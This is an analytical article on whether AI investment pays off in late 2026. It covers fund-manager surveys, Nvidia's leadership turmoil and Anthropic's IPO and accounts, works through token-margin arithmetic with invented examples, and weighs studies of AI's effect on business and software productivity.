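A tail risk is an unlikely event that would do great damage. The one that worried managers most in September and October was a disorderly rise in bond yields, but only 13% chose it in November, according to Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026). Their second greatest worry that month was whether cloud companies could keep up with their growing debts.

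In the same survey, 52% of managers expected at least one AI hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. This is a modest prediction, since one company could cut while the rest spent more, but it is still hard to reconcile with strong confidence in Huang's claim. A company that earned back the cost of its data centers within a year would have little reason to build fewer of them, unless it ran short of power, chips or permission to build.

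Politics may account for some of the change. EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Cut Technology Overweight to 12% Amid AI Spending Concerns* (2026) cites a Reuters report that links the change to fears that data center investment would slow after the US midterm elections, held days before the survey began. Managers could fear such a slowdown without thinking that data centers lose money.

Fund managers had not lost faith in the shares either. HedgeCo's *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that managers still considered owning chipmakers the most crowded trade, and that only 3% predicted a recession. Bank of America's strategists, led by Michael Hartnett, saw the end of "AI euphoria" but not enough fear to make shares a bargain. An investor can think that companies are overspending and still want to own the chipmakers, which profit before their customers do.

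Wells Stringham, a consultant who helps mid-sized companies adopt AI, thought the managers were right to ask when the spending would pay off. He wrote that he saw too many budgets based on press releases and the fear of falling behind. But he rejected the idea that the survey showed AI was worthless, and saw real value in using it for dull work such as software testing and sorting documents. His position suits his consulting business, but it is coherent.

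### Huang's resignation and return

Huang resigned on 12 November amid an investigation into his affair with a woman whom US intelligence agencies suspect of spying for China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair* (2026). Kress became interim chief executive, and Nvidia's board appointed Harvey Jones as its first chair. Burry said the same day that the way companies were financing the AI boom was a greater threat to Nvidia than Huang's departure, according to Duprey's *Michael Burry Says Nvidia's Biggest Problem Isn't Jensen Huang* (2026).

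Nvidia's shares fell 24% in November before it reported results on the 17th. Revenue of $115.8 billion beat the company's forecast, data center revenue rose 110% from a year earlier to $107.6 billion, and gross margin was slightly better than forecast. Nvidia also raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70% to 75%. The company said it had no plans to bring Huang back, according to Euronews' *Nvidia beats forecasts and rules out Huang's return as CEO* (2026).

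A good quarter and a bold forecast lifted Nvidia's shares in August. The shares fell sharply in November despite a better quarter and a bolder forecast that week, in a sell-off that also hit other AI companies. On 23 November the board reversed itself and reinstated Huang. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares were up about 34% by midday.

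A 24% fall takes a rise of about 32% to reverse, so the gain that morning was roughly as large as the loss before the results. Nobody had learned anything new about the profits of AI labs or the cost of data centers over that weekend. The most likely explanation is that most of Nvidia's fall came from the loss of Huang and the scandal around him, and a smaller part from doubts about AI. His return also eased some legal and political fears, because the board said senior US officials had given it confidence that he posed no national security risk.

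Doubts about returns show up more clearly elsewhere. CoreWeave's shares and bonds had fallen out of favor in October, before the scandal. The fund managers answered questions about spending and debt across the industry, and their survey closed on the day Huang resigned. Some may have answered after hearing about the investigation, which President Trump discussed publicly that week, but a scandal at Nvidia seems unlikely to have made them think hyperscalers were building too much.

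The two kinds of worry overlap in one respect. Nolan writes that some investors feared Nvidia's investments in other AI companies, and its support for them, might weaken or collapse without Huang. When he returned, shares rallied well beyond Nvidia, and the S&P 500 index of large US companies rose 5%. If data centers earned back their cost within a year, lenders would compete to finance them no matter who ran Nvidia. Investors who sold other AI shares when Huang left apparently weren't counting on this. A few days of panicky trading may not show what investors believe, but this part of the November fall counts against Huang's claim, even though his private life set it off.

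His supporters had interests too. Paul Graham, founder of the start-up incubator YC, wrote that he had never known the technology world to be "more unanimous about anything." Elon Musk, whose companies build AI, had lobbied for Huang's return. Ives said the board "had no choice." They were defending Huang as Nvidia's leader, which doesn't require believing what he said about tokens.

### Anthropic's debut

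Anthropic went public on 19 November. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, and the price rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Investors bid up a frontier lab's shares in the same week that they sold Nvidia's, which is further reason to think that Nvidia's fall was largely due to causes specific to Nvidia.

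Thomas Terrats (2026), in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, reports that the shares fell below $83 within a week. *Fortune*'s *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) puts them about 45% above that price by 4 December. Swings of that size within about two weeks suggest that investors disagreed widely about what a lab is worth. The offering covered only about 5% of the company, so a fairly small group of buyers set the price for all of it.

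The first-day value was about 27 times Anthropic's annualized revenue, based on the $65 billion figure given earlier. At that price, shareholders were betting that Anthropic's profits would become many times larger, whereas Huang had said that AI was already paying off.

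## Do AI labs make a profit on the tokens they sell?

Huang's claim that tokens are profitable is very probably true of Anthropic. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was far more than it spent on compute, including compute for training. Outsiders cannot check the claim for OpenAI, which has not published what it spends answering customers' requests. Both companies made an operating loss that quarter. Anthropic's was small, and OpenAI's was larger than its revenue.

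### A profitable token and a lab that loses money

A second invented lab sells $100 of tokens, spends $40 on inference to produce them, and spends $80 on training, staff and everything else. Like the first, it makes money on its tokens, 60 cents on each dollar of sales, and still loses $20 overall.

Growth may solve this problem. If customers buy twice as many tokens at the same price, the lab takes in $200 and spends $80 on inference. If its other costs stay at $80, it makes a $40 profit. As long as those costs stay fixed, each dollar of sales it turns away for lack of compute would have added 60 cents of profit. This is what Huang meant when he said more compute would mean more profit. But if the lab has to raise its other costs to $140 to double its sales, it loses $20 again.

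A lab that spent $110 on inference for every $100 of sales would be in much worse trouble, because each new customer would add to its losses. It could recover only by raising prices or making tokens more cheaply.

### Is training an investment or a running cost?

Suppose that $50 of the invented lab's $80 goes on training next year's model and the other $30 on staff and the rest. The model it sells now cost $20 to train a year ago. The lab ends the year with $20 less in the bank, but whether it made a profit depends on how training is counted. Someone who treats training as an investment would subtract the $20 spent on the model that earned this year's sales, which leaves a profit of $10 ($100 − $40 − $20 − $30). Counting training as a running cost means subtracting this year's $50 instead, which gives a loss of $20.

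The two methods give different results only because the training budget is growing. If the lab spent $50 on training every year, both would show a loss of $20. Treating training as an investment therefore assumes that the next model will earn more than the current one, and the lab still has to spend the money.

Labs also replace their models quickly. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that are at most six months old. Even if a lab spread the cost of training over a model's working life, it would have to expense most of that cost within about a year, so training looks more like a running cost than the cost of a building.

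However, the 80% figure exaggerates how fast sales would disappear. Customers often move to a lab's newest model because it is better, and many would have kept paying for the old one if the lab had released nothing new. It is harder to tell whether they would have stayed if a rival had released a better model, but both labs have recently given some evidence on this.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, connects the slowdown with a period of weaker models, when users disliked several versions of Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50% in the third quarter, helped by the popular GPT-6, and then stopped growing.

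*OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that sources told the *Wall Street Journal* that GPT-6.2's poor reception was at least partly to blame for two months of flat revenue at OpenAI. It cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, nearly seven weeks into that period.

In both cases the lab lost growth but kept its existing sales. This somewhat supports the view that training is partly an investment, but a few months is a short test, and both labs kept training new models during that time. Nobody knows how long customers would stay with a lab that stopped training new models.

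### Anthropic's accounts

OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion in combined annualized revenue by July 2026, according to *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), in which the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year.

*Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Anthropic filed on 2 November before selling shares, updates the company's accounts to the end of September. The 2026 figures are unaudited. In the table below, the first-quarter figures for compute and operating result are the totals in Sacra's *Anthropic* minus the later quarters.

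| 2026, in billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 | 33.2 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 | 18.8 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | 1.40 | 2.08 | 1.72 | 1.77 |
| Operating result | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 | −1.3 |

*Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the compute figures cover training as well as inference. In early 2025 Anthropic earned about 40 cents for each dollar it spent on compute, so the ratio improved a lot in little more than a year.

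As Sacra says, these figures do not establish a gross margin, but they do show the most that inference could have cost. Anthropic's total compute cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter, so inference cost at most that much. At least 42 cents of each dollar therefore remained after inference, before other direct costs such as customer support.

The margin on inference was probably higher. In a rough calculation, 22V Research (2026) assumes that Anthropic sells half of its compute to customers. If half of the third-quarter compute bill was spent on inference, tokens cost about 29 cents per dollar of revenue, a margin of 71%. Galileo Research (2026) gave a similar figure in May, citing a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's inference margin had risen from 38% to over 70%. Both figures are outsiders' estimates.

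Before the prospectus came out, PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's gross margin for the second quarter at about 44%, which now looks too low. Anthropic's total compute costs were 48% of its revenue that quarter. Even if none of that had gone to training, other direct costs would have had to be 8% of revenue to bring the margin down to 44%.

The third quarter was less encouraging. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the second quarter and spending on compute by $4.3 billion, so Anthropic spent about 80 cents more on compute for each additional dollar of revenue. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation that it had rented $5.0 billion of computing capacity at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts.

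Some of the extra compute presumably went to training, so the additional tokens may have earned much more than 20 cents on the dollar. But the result still matters for Huang's argument, because a lab that wants more compute right away has to pay the short-term price and will make less profit on the extra tokens than it does on average. Anthropic expects to replace this compute with cheaper long-term capacity as new data centers open.

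The third-quarter loss also included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The company's own adjusted margin, which also excludes share-based pay, fell from 19% to 15%, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the nine months, after using $2 billion a year earlier.

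Of Anthropic's $104.0 billion net loss for the same nine months, $94.3 billion (91%) was a non-cash charge for changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, the same kind of charge as in the first half of the year. In effect, Anthropic reported most of this loss because its own shares had become more valuable. The notes do reduce the other shareholders' stakes, but that is a cost of how Anthropic raised money and doesn't affect the cost of a token.

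The operating loss accounts for another $1.3 billion. Sacra doesn't break down the remaining $8.5 billion, about $7.7 billion of which is from the first half of the year.

### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI is still private, so most of its figures come from leaks. In 2025 it had an operating loss of $20.9 billion, or $1.60 for each dollar of sales, according to the audited accounts that capefearadvisors describes.

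Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. That puts OpenAI's revenue at about $10 billion. OpenAI's operating loss in the latest quarter was $13.5 billion, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). If both figures are right, OpenAI lost about $1.35 for each dollar of sales, slightly less than in 2025, although it was losing money much faster overall.

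OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's expectations. In October, it reportedly expected $70 billion or more by the end of the year. OpenAI told Forlini that annualized revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter and that its advertising was "scaling rapidly."

Annualized revenue can be an unreliable measure. Landymore reports that OpenAI adds its income from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year. The company declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure. A flat result is still informative if OpenAI used the same method in September and November, and a company about to sell shares has a strong incentive to choose a method that makes its revenue look high.

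OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it planned at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027. A source told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for about three years at that rate. But OpenAI has also committed to about $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade, as 박 reports in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (2026).

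None of this shows that OpenAI sells tokens below cost, because its losses might come entirely from training, staff and free users. Its paying customers could then be as profitable as Anthropic's. Galileo, citing leaked accounts, wrote in May that both labs would be close to an operating profit without their training costs. If that was still true in the autumn, training explains most of OpenAI's loss, but the leak is too old and indirect to settle the question.

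### What moves the margin

A token's cost depends on what a machine costs and how many tokens it sells:

cost per token = cost of a machine per hour ÷ tokens sold per hour

Suppose the invented lab rents a machine for $12 an hour. The machine could produce 5 million tokens an hour, but customers keep it busy only 60% of the time, so the lab sells 3 million. Each million costs the lab $4. It charges $10 and keeps $6, which is the 60 cents on the dollar given earlier.

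| Change | Cost per million tokens | Price per million | Left from each dollar of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4 | $10 | 60 cents |
| Machine busy 30% of the time | $8 | $10 | 20 cents |
| Price halves | $4 | $5 | 20 cents |
| Price halves and the machine's output doubles | $2 | $5 | 60 cents |

In the last row, the lab's margin has fully recovered, but the lab earns only $3 per million tokens, down from $6. It has to sell twice as many tokens to have the same amount left for training and staff.

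22V Research expects something like the last row for Anthropic. It thinks token prices will fall, but that new chips will produce so many more tokens from the same electricity that margins could still grow. Nvidia said in August that tokens would cost 35 times less on Vera Rubin than on Grace Blackwell Ultra, an earlier system. That figure probably reflects favorable conditions, since it comes from the chipmaker. Even if it is accurate, competing labs can buy the same machines, so customers may get most of the saving.

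In 22V's calculation, Anthropic's machines are busy 60% of the time and half of their capacity goes to customers, so only about 30% of capacity earns revenue. A lab could raise that share by training less, but it would risk falling behind.

When an agent works longer, customers who pay by the token pay more, but the lab bears the extra cost for those on a flat monthly subscription. Usage charges made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions 21%, so longer agent runs mostly increase its sales.

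Anthropic can still lose money on a subscription. Its cheapest individual plan costs $20 a month, which is also the list price of a million output tokens (the ones a model writes) from its Opus 5.5 model. If those tokens cost Anthropic 40% of the list price, as in the invented example, it would lose money on a subscriber who used more than 2.5 million of them in a month.

In one experiment that Sacra describes, about 950 of Anthropic's agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours. At that average rate, one agent running continuously would pass 2.5 million tokens in about ten days, although many would be input tokens, which are cheaper. Anthropic protects itself by limiting how much use each plan includes and charging for anything beyond that. These limits work, but they also prevent a subscriber from running many agents all month for $20.

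*Free users* matter much more to OpenAI. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users in August, and OpenAI announced in December that 100 million people were paying for it, so about nine users in ten pay nothing. Advertising brings in $3 billion a year at its current rate, or a little over $3 per free user. Some free users may later subscribe, but until they do, OpenAI has to answer their questions very cheaply or cover the cost from other sales.

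A lab that sells through a cloud company's marketplace may have to share the revenue. Suppose the invented lab's customer pays the $100 through a marketplace and the cloud company keeps $20. After spending $40 on inference, the lab has $40 left instead of $60. Depending on which accounting rules apply, it reports either $100 of revenue with a 40% margin or $80 with a 50% margin. In *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), Futurum Group warned in June that Anthropic's annualized revenue was a poor guide for this reason, and advised investors to use revenue after the partners' share.

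Open models limit what labs can charge. The Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a very large open model, in July 2026, and American companies such as Fireworks sell access to it without having paid for its training. In the invented example, a company like that could sell a million tokens for $5, make a dollar on them and have no $50 training bill to cover. A lab charging $10 needs a model that customers think is worth the extra $5.

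Some customers have already decided that it isn't, at least for part of their work. Cursor, which makes programming tools, built its Composer 2.5 model on an earlier version of Kimi. Forlini reports that Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in December.

Labs also undercut one another. OpenAI has aggressively cut the prices it charges developers, according to Sacra, and companies often move work between labs when a new model comes out. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched its own legal product.

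Lower prices have so far had a modest effect on Anthropic's revenue. The company estimated that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about $6.0 billion, so they reduced growth by about a tenth. Competition may not explain all of this, since a lab may also cut prices because its own costs have fallen.

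### The case for profitable tokens, and the reply

Anthropic's cash balance is better evidence for Huang's claim than any estimate of its margin. Mowshowitz notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. It had used only about $10 billion of investors' money since its founding, even after paying to train every model it had made. If Anthropic had sold tokens well below cost, it could hardly have reached $17 billion of revenue in a quarter and kept so much of its cash.

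Anthropic's existing customers were together spending about nine times as much as a year earlier (a net revenue retention of about 900%), so they don't seem to be losing interest as the novelty wears off. The company's second-quarter operating profit was $974 million, above the $559 million it had told investors to expect.

The best reply accepts all this and points to Anthropic's commitments to pay for compute. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, emphasizes that these commitments are largely fixed while customers can leave, so a slowdown in demand would squeeze the company's margins. By November the commitments had grown to $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September. Customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of revenue that Anthropic had yet to earn. Tully adds that Anthropic has begun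 to buy chips for some data centers itself, so the very low capital expenditure that helped its free cash flow in the first half of the year is unlikely to last.

Fixed commitments also affect whether a token counts as profitable. If the invented lab has to pay for its machine whether or not anyone uses it, producing an extra million tokens costs almost nothing. The lab would gain by selling them for $3, even though the machine costs an average of $4 per million tokens sold. Rivals with idle machines would also cut their prices. Each lab could then truthfully say that selling another token would add to its profit, even if all of them were losing money overall.

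Labs were short of compute in late 2026, so this had not happened. But Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how much it needs to grow to stay safe. Apart from compute and the donation charges, its operating costs in the third quarter were about $5.7 billion, or $23 billion a year. Adding the $69.8 billion gives about $92 billion. That overstates the bill somewhat, because Anthropic pays part of its staff costs in shares and can spread the cost of any equipment it buys over several years. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October, so it would need to grow by about another 15% to cover everything. It grew by three times as much in the third quarter. OpenAI has much further to go, and its revenue has stopped growing.

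## Do the businesses that buy AI earn more than it costs them?

Some businesses probably earn more from AI than it costs them, but by early 2026 most had noticed no effect on their productivity. Researchers who measured AI's effects on programming found large gains in how much code people write and much smaller gains in finished software. Most of their data predates the models of late 2026, so it probably understates what AI can now do for a buyer.

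### Huang's $9 trillion

In June 2026, Huang estimated AI's value to its buyers. He told an audience in Taipei that the world's software developers earn $3 trillion in salaries and could now produce $9 trillion of work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's GTC Taipei 2026 keynote* (2026). He counted 30 to 40 million developers, which implies an average salary of $75,000 to $100,000.

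Huang's evidence came from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The number of commits, or saved changes to a program, nearly tripled there between 2023 and early 2026, while the number of professional developers did not. According to Quartr's *NVIDIA (NVDA) GTC Taipei 2026 Keynote summary* (2026), Huang took this to mean that developers had tripled their productivity, so he multiplied their salaries by three.

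In this calculation, Huang assumes that developers' work used to be worth exactly their salaries. That is probably too low, since companies usually hire people who bring in more than they cost. But he also assumes that AI caused the whole rise in commits, that the average commit is worth as much as before, and that customers want three times as much software at the old price. These assumptions push the figure up, and he left out the cost of the AI.

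Good evidence supports the tripling of commits, at least among people who use the tools. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, matching those who took up AI tools with similar developers who had not. Commits rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with agents that work on their own.

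The gains shrank at each later stage. According to Quartz (2026), the study found that developers using conversational tools wrote 741% more lines of code but submitted only 65% more code for review and put out 20% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

If releases are a better measure of output than commits, Huang's $3 trillion becomes $3.6 trillion rather than $9 trillion, and his estimate of the gain is ten times too high. But a gain of $600 billion a year is still about six times the annualized revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had together reached by July, so programming tools could be a bargain even if his estimate is that far off. The $600 billion figure is generous, because it assumes that every developer gains as much as users of the tools did and that people want the extra releases.

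### Randomized experiments

The most reliable way to measure AI's effect is to assign it at random, because the groups should then differ only in whether they have AI. Few such experiments measure what a buyer earns. An online retailer ran some when it added generative AI to seven workflows that serve its customers, and *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2026) examines the effect on its revenue. The 2025 version of the paper reported that sales rose by as much as 16.3% in one workflow and not at all in some others. The retailer kept its prices the same, so discounts do not explain the increase. This is good evidence that AI can raise a company's revenue, although some of those sales may otherwise have gone to competitors.

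In the best-known experiment on programmers, by contrast, AI slowed them down. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had 16 experienced developers work on their own open-source projects and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Skeptics still cite this result, but it concerns tools from early 2025 and programmers who knew their code very well.

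METR began a larger experiment that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten developers from the first study now took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

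METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take 20 hours without AI but two with it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also made developers less willing to work without AI.

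In a pilot published in November 2026, METR got around this problem by giving everyone AI and the same task. It randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models, and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a model-training script. Fable users needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus users achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times, according to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026).

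Everyone in the pilot used AI, so it can't show how much AI helps overall. It also used a single task with an obvious score, which suits AI better than most office work. But if newer models can make that much difference, companies may get considerably more from AI at the end of 2026 than they did in the studies that follow.

### From more code to finished software

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) is the largest study of AI inside companies, covering 718 firms and about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026. It uses records of coding, task tracking and meetings from Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams, to compare firms that adopted AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. The comparison is valid if the firms would otherwise have developed similarly. Chen and Stratton argue that this condition holds, because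 the date of adoption depends largely on how long legal and security approval takes.

Agents increased the amount of code but had no clear effect on finished work, measured by the tasks and projects that engineers completed. The table compares these results with those for conversational tools on GitHub.

| Study | Lines of code | Code submitted for review | Finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues, conversational tools | 741% more | 65% more | 20% more releases |
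| Chen and Stratton, agents | 30% more | 23% more | No clear change, at most 12% more |

The two studies differ so much on lines of code partly because they cover different people. Demirer and colleagues followed individuals who used the tools, while Chen and Stratton counted everyone at firms that had adopted them, including engineers who hardly used them. In both studies, much of the gain disappears before the software is finished.

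Code review is the main obstacle, according to Chen and Stratton. At most companies, a second engineer has to approve a change before it goes into the product. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes for revision. Chen and Stratton also found no sign that engineers were completing bigger tasks rather than more of them.

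Demirer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that if AI becomes 10% cheaper relative to people, the ratio of AI to human effort rises by only about 2.5%. Companies still need people for the remaining steps, so software still costs money to produce even when the code is almost free. But Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI tools can also resolve later bottlenecks, as long as the process doesn't depend on technical or institutional knowledge.

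Chen and Stratton's result doesn't show that firms lost money on agents. Suppose an engineer costs a company $200,000 a year and an agent adds $10,000. If the engineer's work is worth what it costs, the company breaks even when the engineer finishes 5% more of it. The study isn't precise enough to distinguish a 5% gain from no gain. It does rule out anything close to Huang's tripling at the average firm, at least up to March 2026.

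Huang also used his $9 trillion figure to argue that companies would hire more engineers, and called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense" (PC Gamer, 2026). Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment, but their estimate for engineers is too imprecise to rule out a drop in employment of more than 10%.

### What executives report

In August 2025, news outlets reported that 95% of companies' AI pilots had produced no return. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from MIT's NANDA project based on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses and a review of about 300 publicly known AI projects. The report counted a tool as a success only if it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, and looked for that effect within about six months.

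The headline also misstated the figure. About 5% of *all* the organizations had put a custom AI tool into successful use, but only about 20% had tried one in a pilot, so by the report's numbers roughly a quarter of the pilots succeeded. General chatbots did better, with about 40% of organizations using them. The sample was small and not random, and the report recommended technology for connecting AI agents, which the project behind the report develops.

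Larger surveys have since found less dramatic results, though not strongly positive ones. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

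Duke University and two regional Federal Reserve banks asked 734 American finance executives more directly about money, also around the end of 2025. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, subtracted the change in employment that executives attributed to AI from the change in revenue they attributed to it:

growth in revenue per worker from AI = revenue growth from AI − employment growth from AI

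The average gain was 0.6% in 2025 and an expected 1.8% in 2026, with the largest gains in finance and in services that employ highly skilled people. This is consistent with the four-country survey, because the average would be 0.6% if one firm in ten gained 6% and the rest gained nothing.

The same executives estimated that AI raised output per worker by an average of 1.8% in 2025, according to the *AI Survey Appendix*. That is three times the gain in revenue per worker. Baslandze and colleagues think revenue lags because staff spend time experimenting and learning before a company has more to sell. They point out that the gains executives perceived in 2025 closely match the revenue gains those executives expected for 2026. But both figures come from the same people, who might have given the same answers if they were simply too optimistic about AI.

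Even these small gains could cover the cost of AI, because the typical firm spends so little on it. The median firm in the survey had revenue of $46 million and expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, less than 0.1% of its revenue. If AI raised that revenue by 0.6%, the firm would take in another $276,000 and break even if it kept 13 cents of each extra dollar after the other costs of supplying its customers. If the gain reached the expected 1.8%, it would need to keep about 4 cents. This rough calculation relies on the executives' own view of AI's effects and leaves out the time staff spent learning to use it.

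Firms expected to spend $8.3 million on average, more than 200 times the median, so a few very large buyers account for most of the spending. Labs depend far more on those buyers than on the typical firm, and the results of a company with a few subscriptions are a poor guide to the large buyers' results.

Figures for the whole economy are even harder to interpret. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that productivity had grown by 1.9% more than expected since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, according to Fortune (2026). The economist Daron Acemoglu had predicted in 2024 that AI would add only 0.5% over ten years. The St. Louis figure compares productivity with an earlier trend, so it includes the effects of everything else that changed after 2022 as well as any effect of AI.

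### GitHub's rewrite

Individual companies' accounts are weaker evidence than any of these studies, since companies rarely publicize failed projects. But these accounts show what AI costs a buyer in practice. One of the most detailed comes from GitHub, which used its own Copilot agents to rewrite the software that runs them. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of code in the programming language Rust.

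GitHub's AI-assisted rewrite of its Copilot runtime in Rust took about three and a half months and $120,000 in tokens, according to Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). Stephen Toub, the engineer who led it, estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. GitHub continued other work on the software during the rewrite. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the company replaced one component at a time, in 128 separate submissions with automated tests and human review.

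The $120,000 covers only the tokens. Toub also spent about three weeks on the project. Teammates reviewed the work and built the code that lets other programs use the new software (Jovanović, 2026, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*). Engineers also helped with builds and with connecting the old and new code (Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*). GitHub already had tests to run against each new piece, but a company without good tests would have to write them first.

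Some costs may come later. Jovanović points out that no human read all 800,000 lines. Engineers will have to find and fix any errors the tests and reviewers missed, in code that nobody on the team wrote by hand.

A rough calculation suggests that the rewrite was still cheap. If five engineers, each costing $300,000 a year, would have needed a year to do it by hand, that would have cost $1.5 million. With agents, GitHub paid $120,000 for tokens and about $17,000 for Toub's three weeks. If his colleagues' help took a full year of one engineer's time, the total would be about $437,000, less than a third as much.

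However, GitHub didn't save the difference. Toub writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents." Without AI, GitHub would probably have kept the old software and spent nothing. The $437,000 in the example is therefore an extra expense, which pays off only if the new software earns or saves more than that.

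GitHub's benchmarks show the new software running 3 to 6 times faster as a separate program and 6 to 21 times faster inside another one, an option that users still have to turn on. The extra speed could cut server bills or attract customers, but the benchmarks don't measure either. GitHub also had another reason to carry out the project and write about it, because the rewrite is good advertising for Copilot, which GitHub sells.

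Other rewrites also cost more than their headline figures. Engineers at Bun, a programming tool that Anthropic owns, moved about 535,000 lines of code to Rust in 11 days. Willison (2026) estimates that the tokens cost $165,000, which Anthropic's own staff don't have to pay. Asana, which makes project-management software, spent about $12,000 on a run of AI agents to replace an old testing tool. But a manager there told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* that the work had begun in 2024 and that much of the early phase went into getting the code into shape.

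Rewrites also suit AI agents unusually well, because the old program shows what the new one should do, so tests can catch many of the mistakes. Engineer's Codex notes that designing something new is harder, because often nobody can say in advance what the right result is. It adds that even in a rewrite, agents tend to miss behavior hidden in the old system. Anthropic has a commercial interest in encouraging rewrites, but it still warns that they can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and need a business case.

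### Why faster work may not raise profits

The invented insurer pays $100 a year for an agent and saves $130 of staff time. If checking the agent's decisions and correcting mistakes takes $40 of staff time, the insurer saves only $90 and loses $10 a year overall. The engineers in Chen and Stratton's study had a similar problem, because faster coding left them with more code to review.

A business also has to turn the time it saves into money. If claims staff finish early, the insurer gains only by employing fewer of them or giving them other work that brings in revenue. Few companies had cut their payrolls by the end of 2025. The finance executives reported almost no effect on employment or costs, and expected AI to reduce total employment by less than 0.4% in 2026. Companies that had bought AI to improve their products or reach more customers tended to have larger gains.

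Reorganizing a business also takes time. An insurer that gives its AI agent to staff who follow the old procedure may gain little until it changes who approves a claim and when. A company spends time and money on the change first and sees the benefit later, a pattern economists call a productivity J-curve. This happened with earlier technologies and is a reasonable explanation for weak early results, but people can also use it to excuse almost any disappointing year. Comparing the results for 2026 with the executives' forecast of a 1.8% gain will be a useful test.

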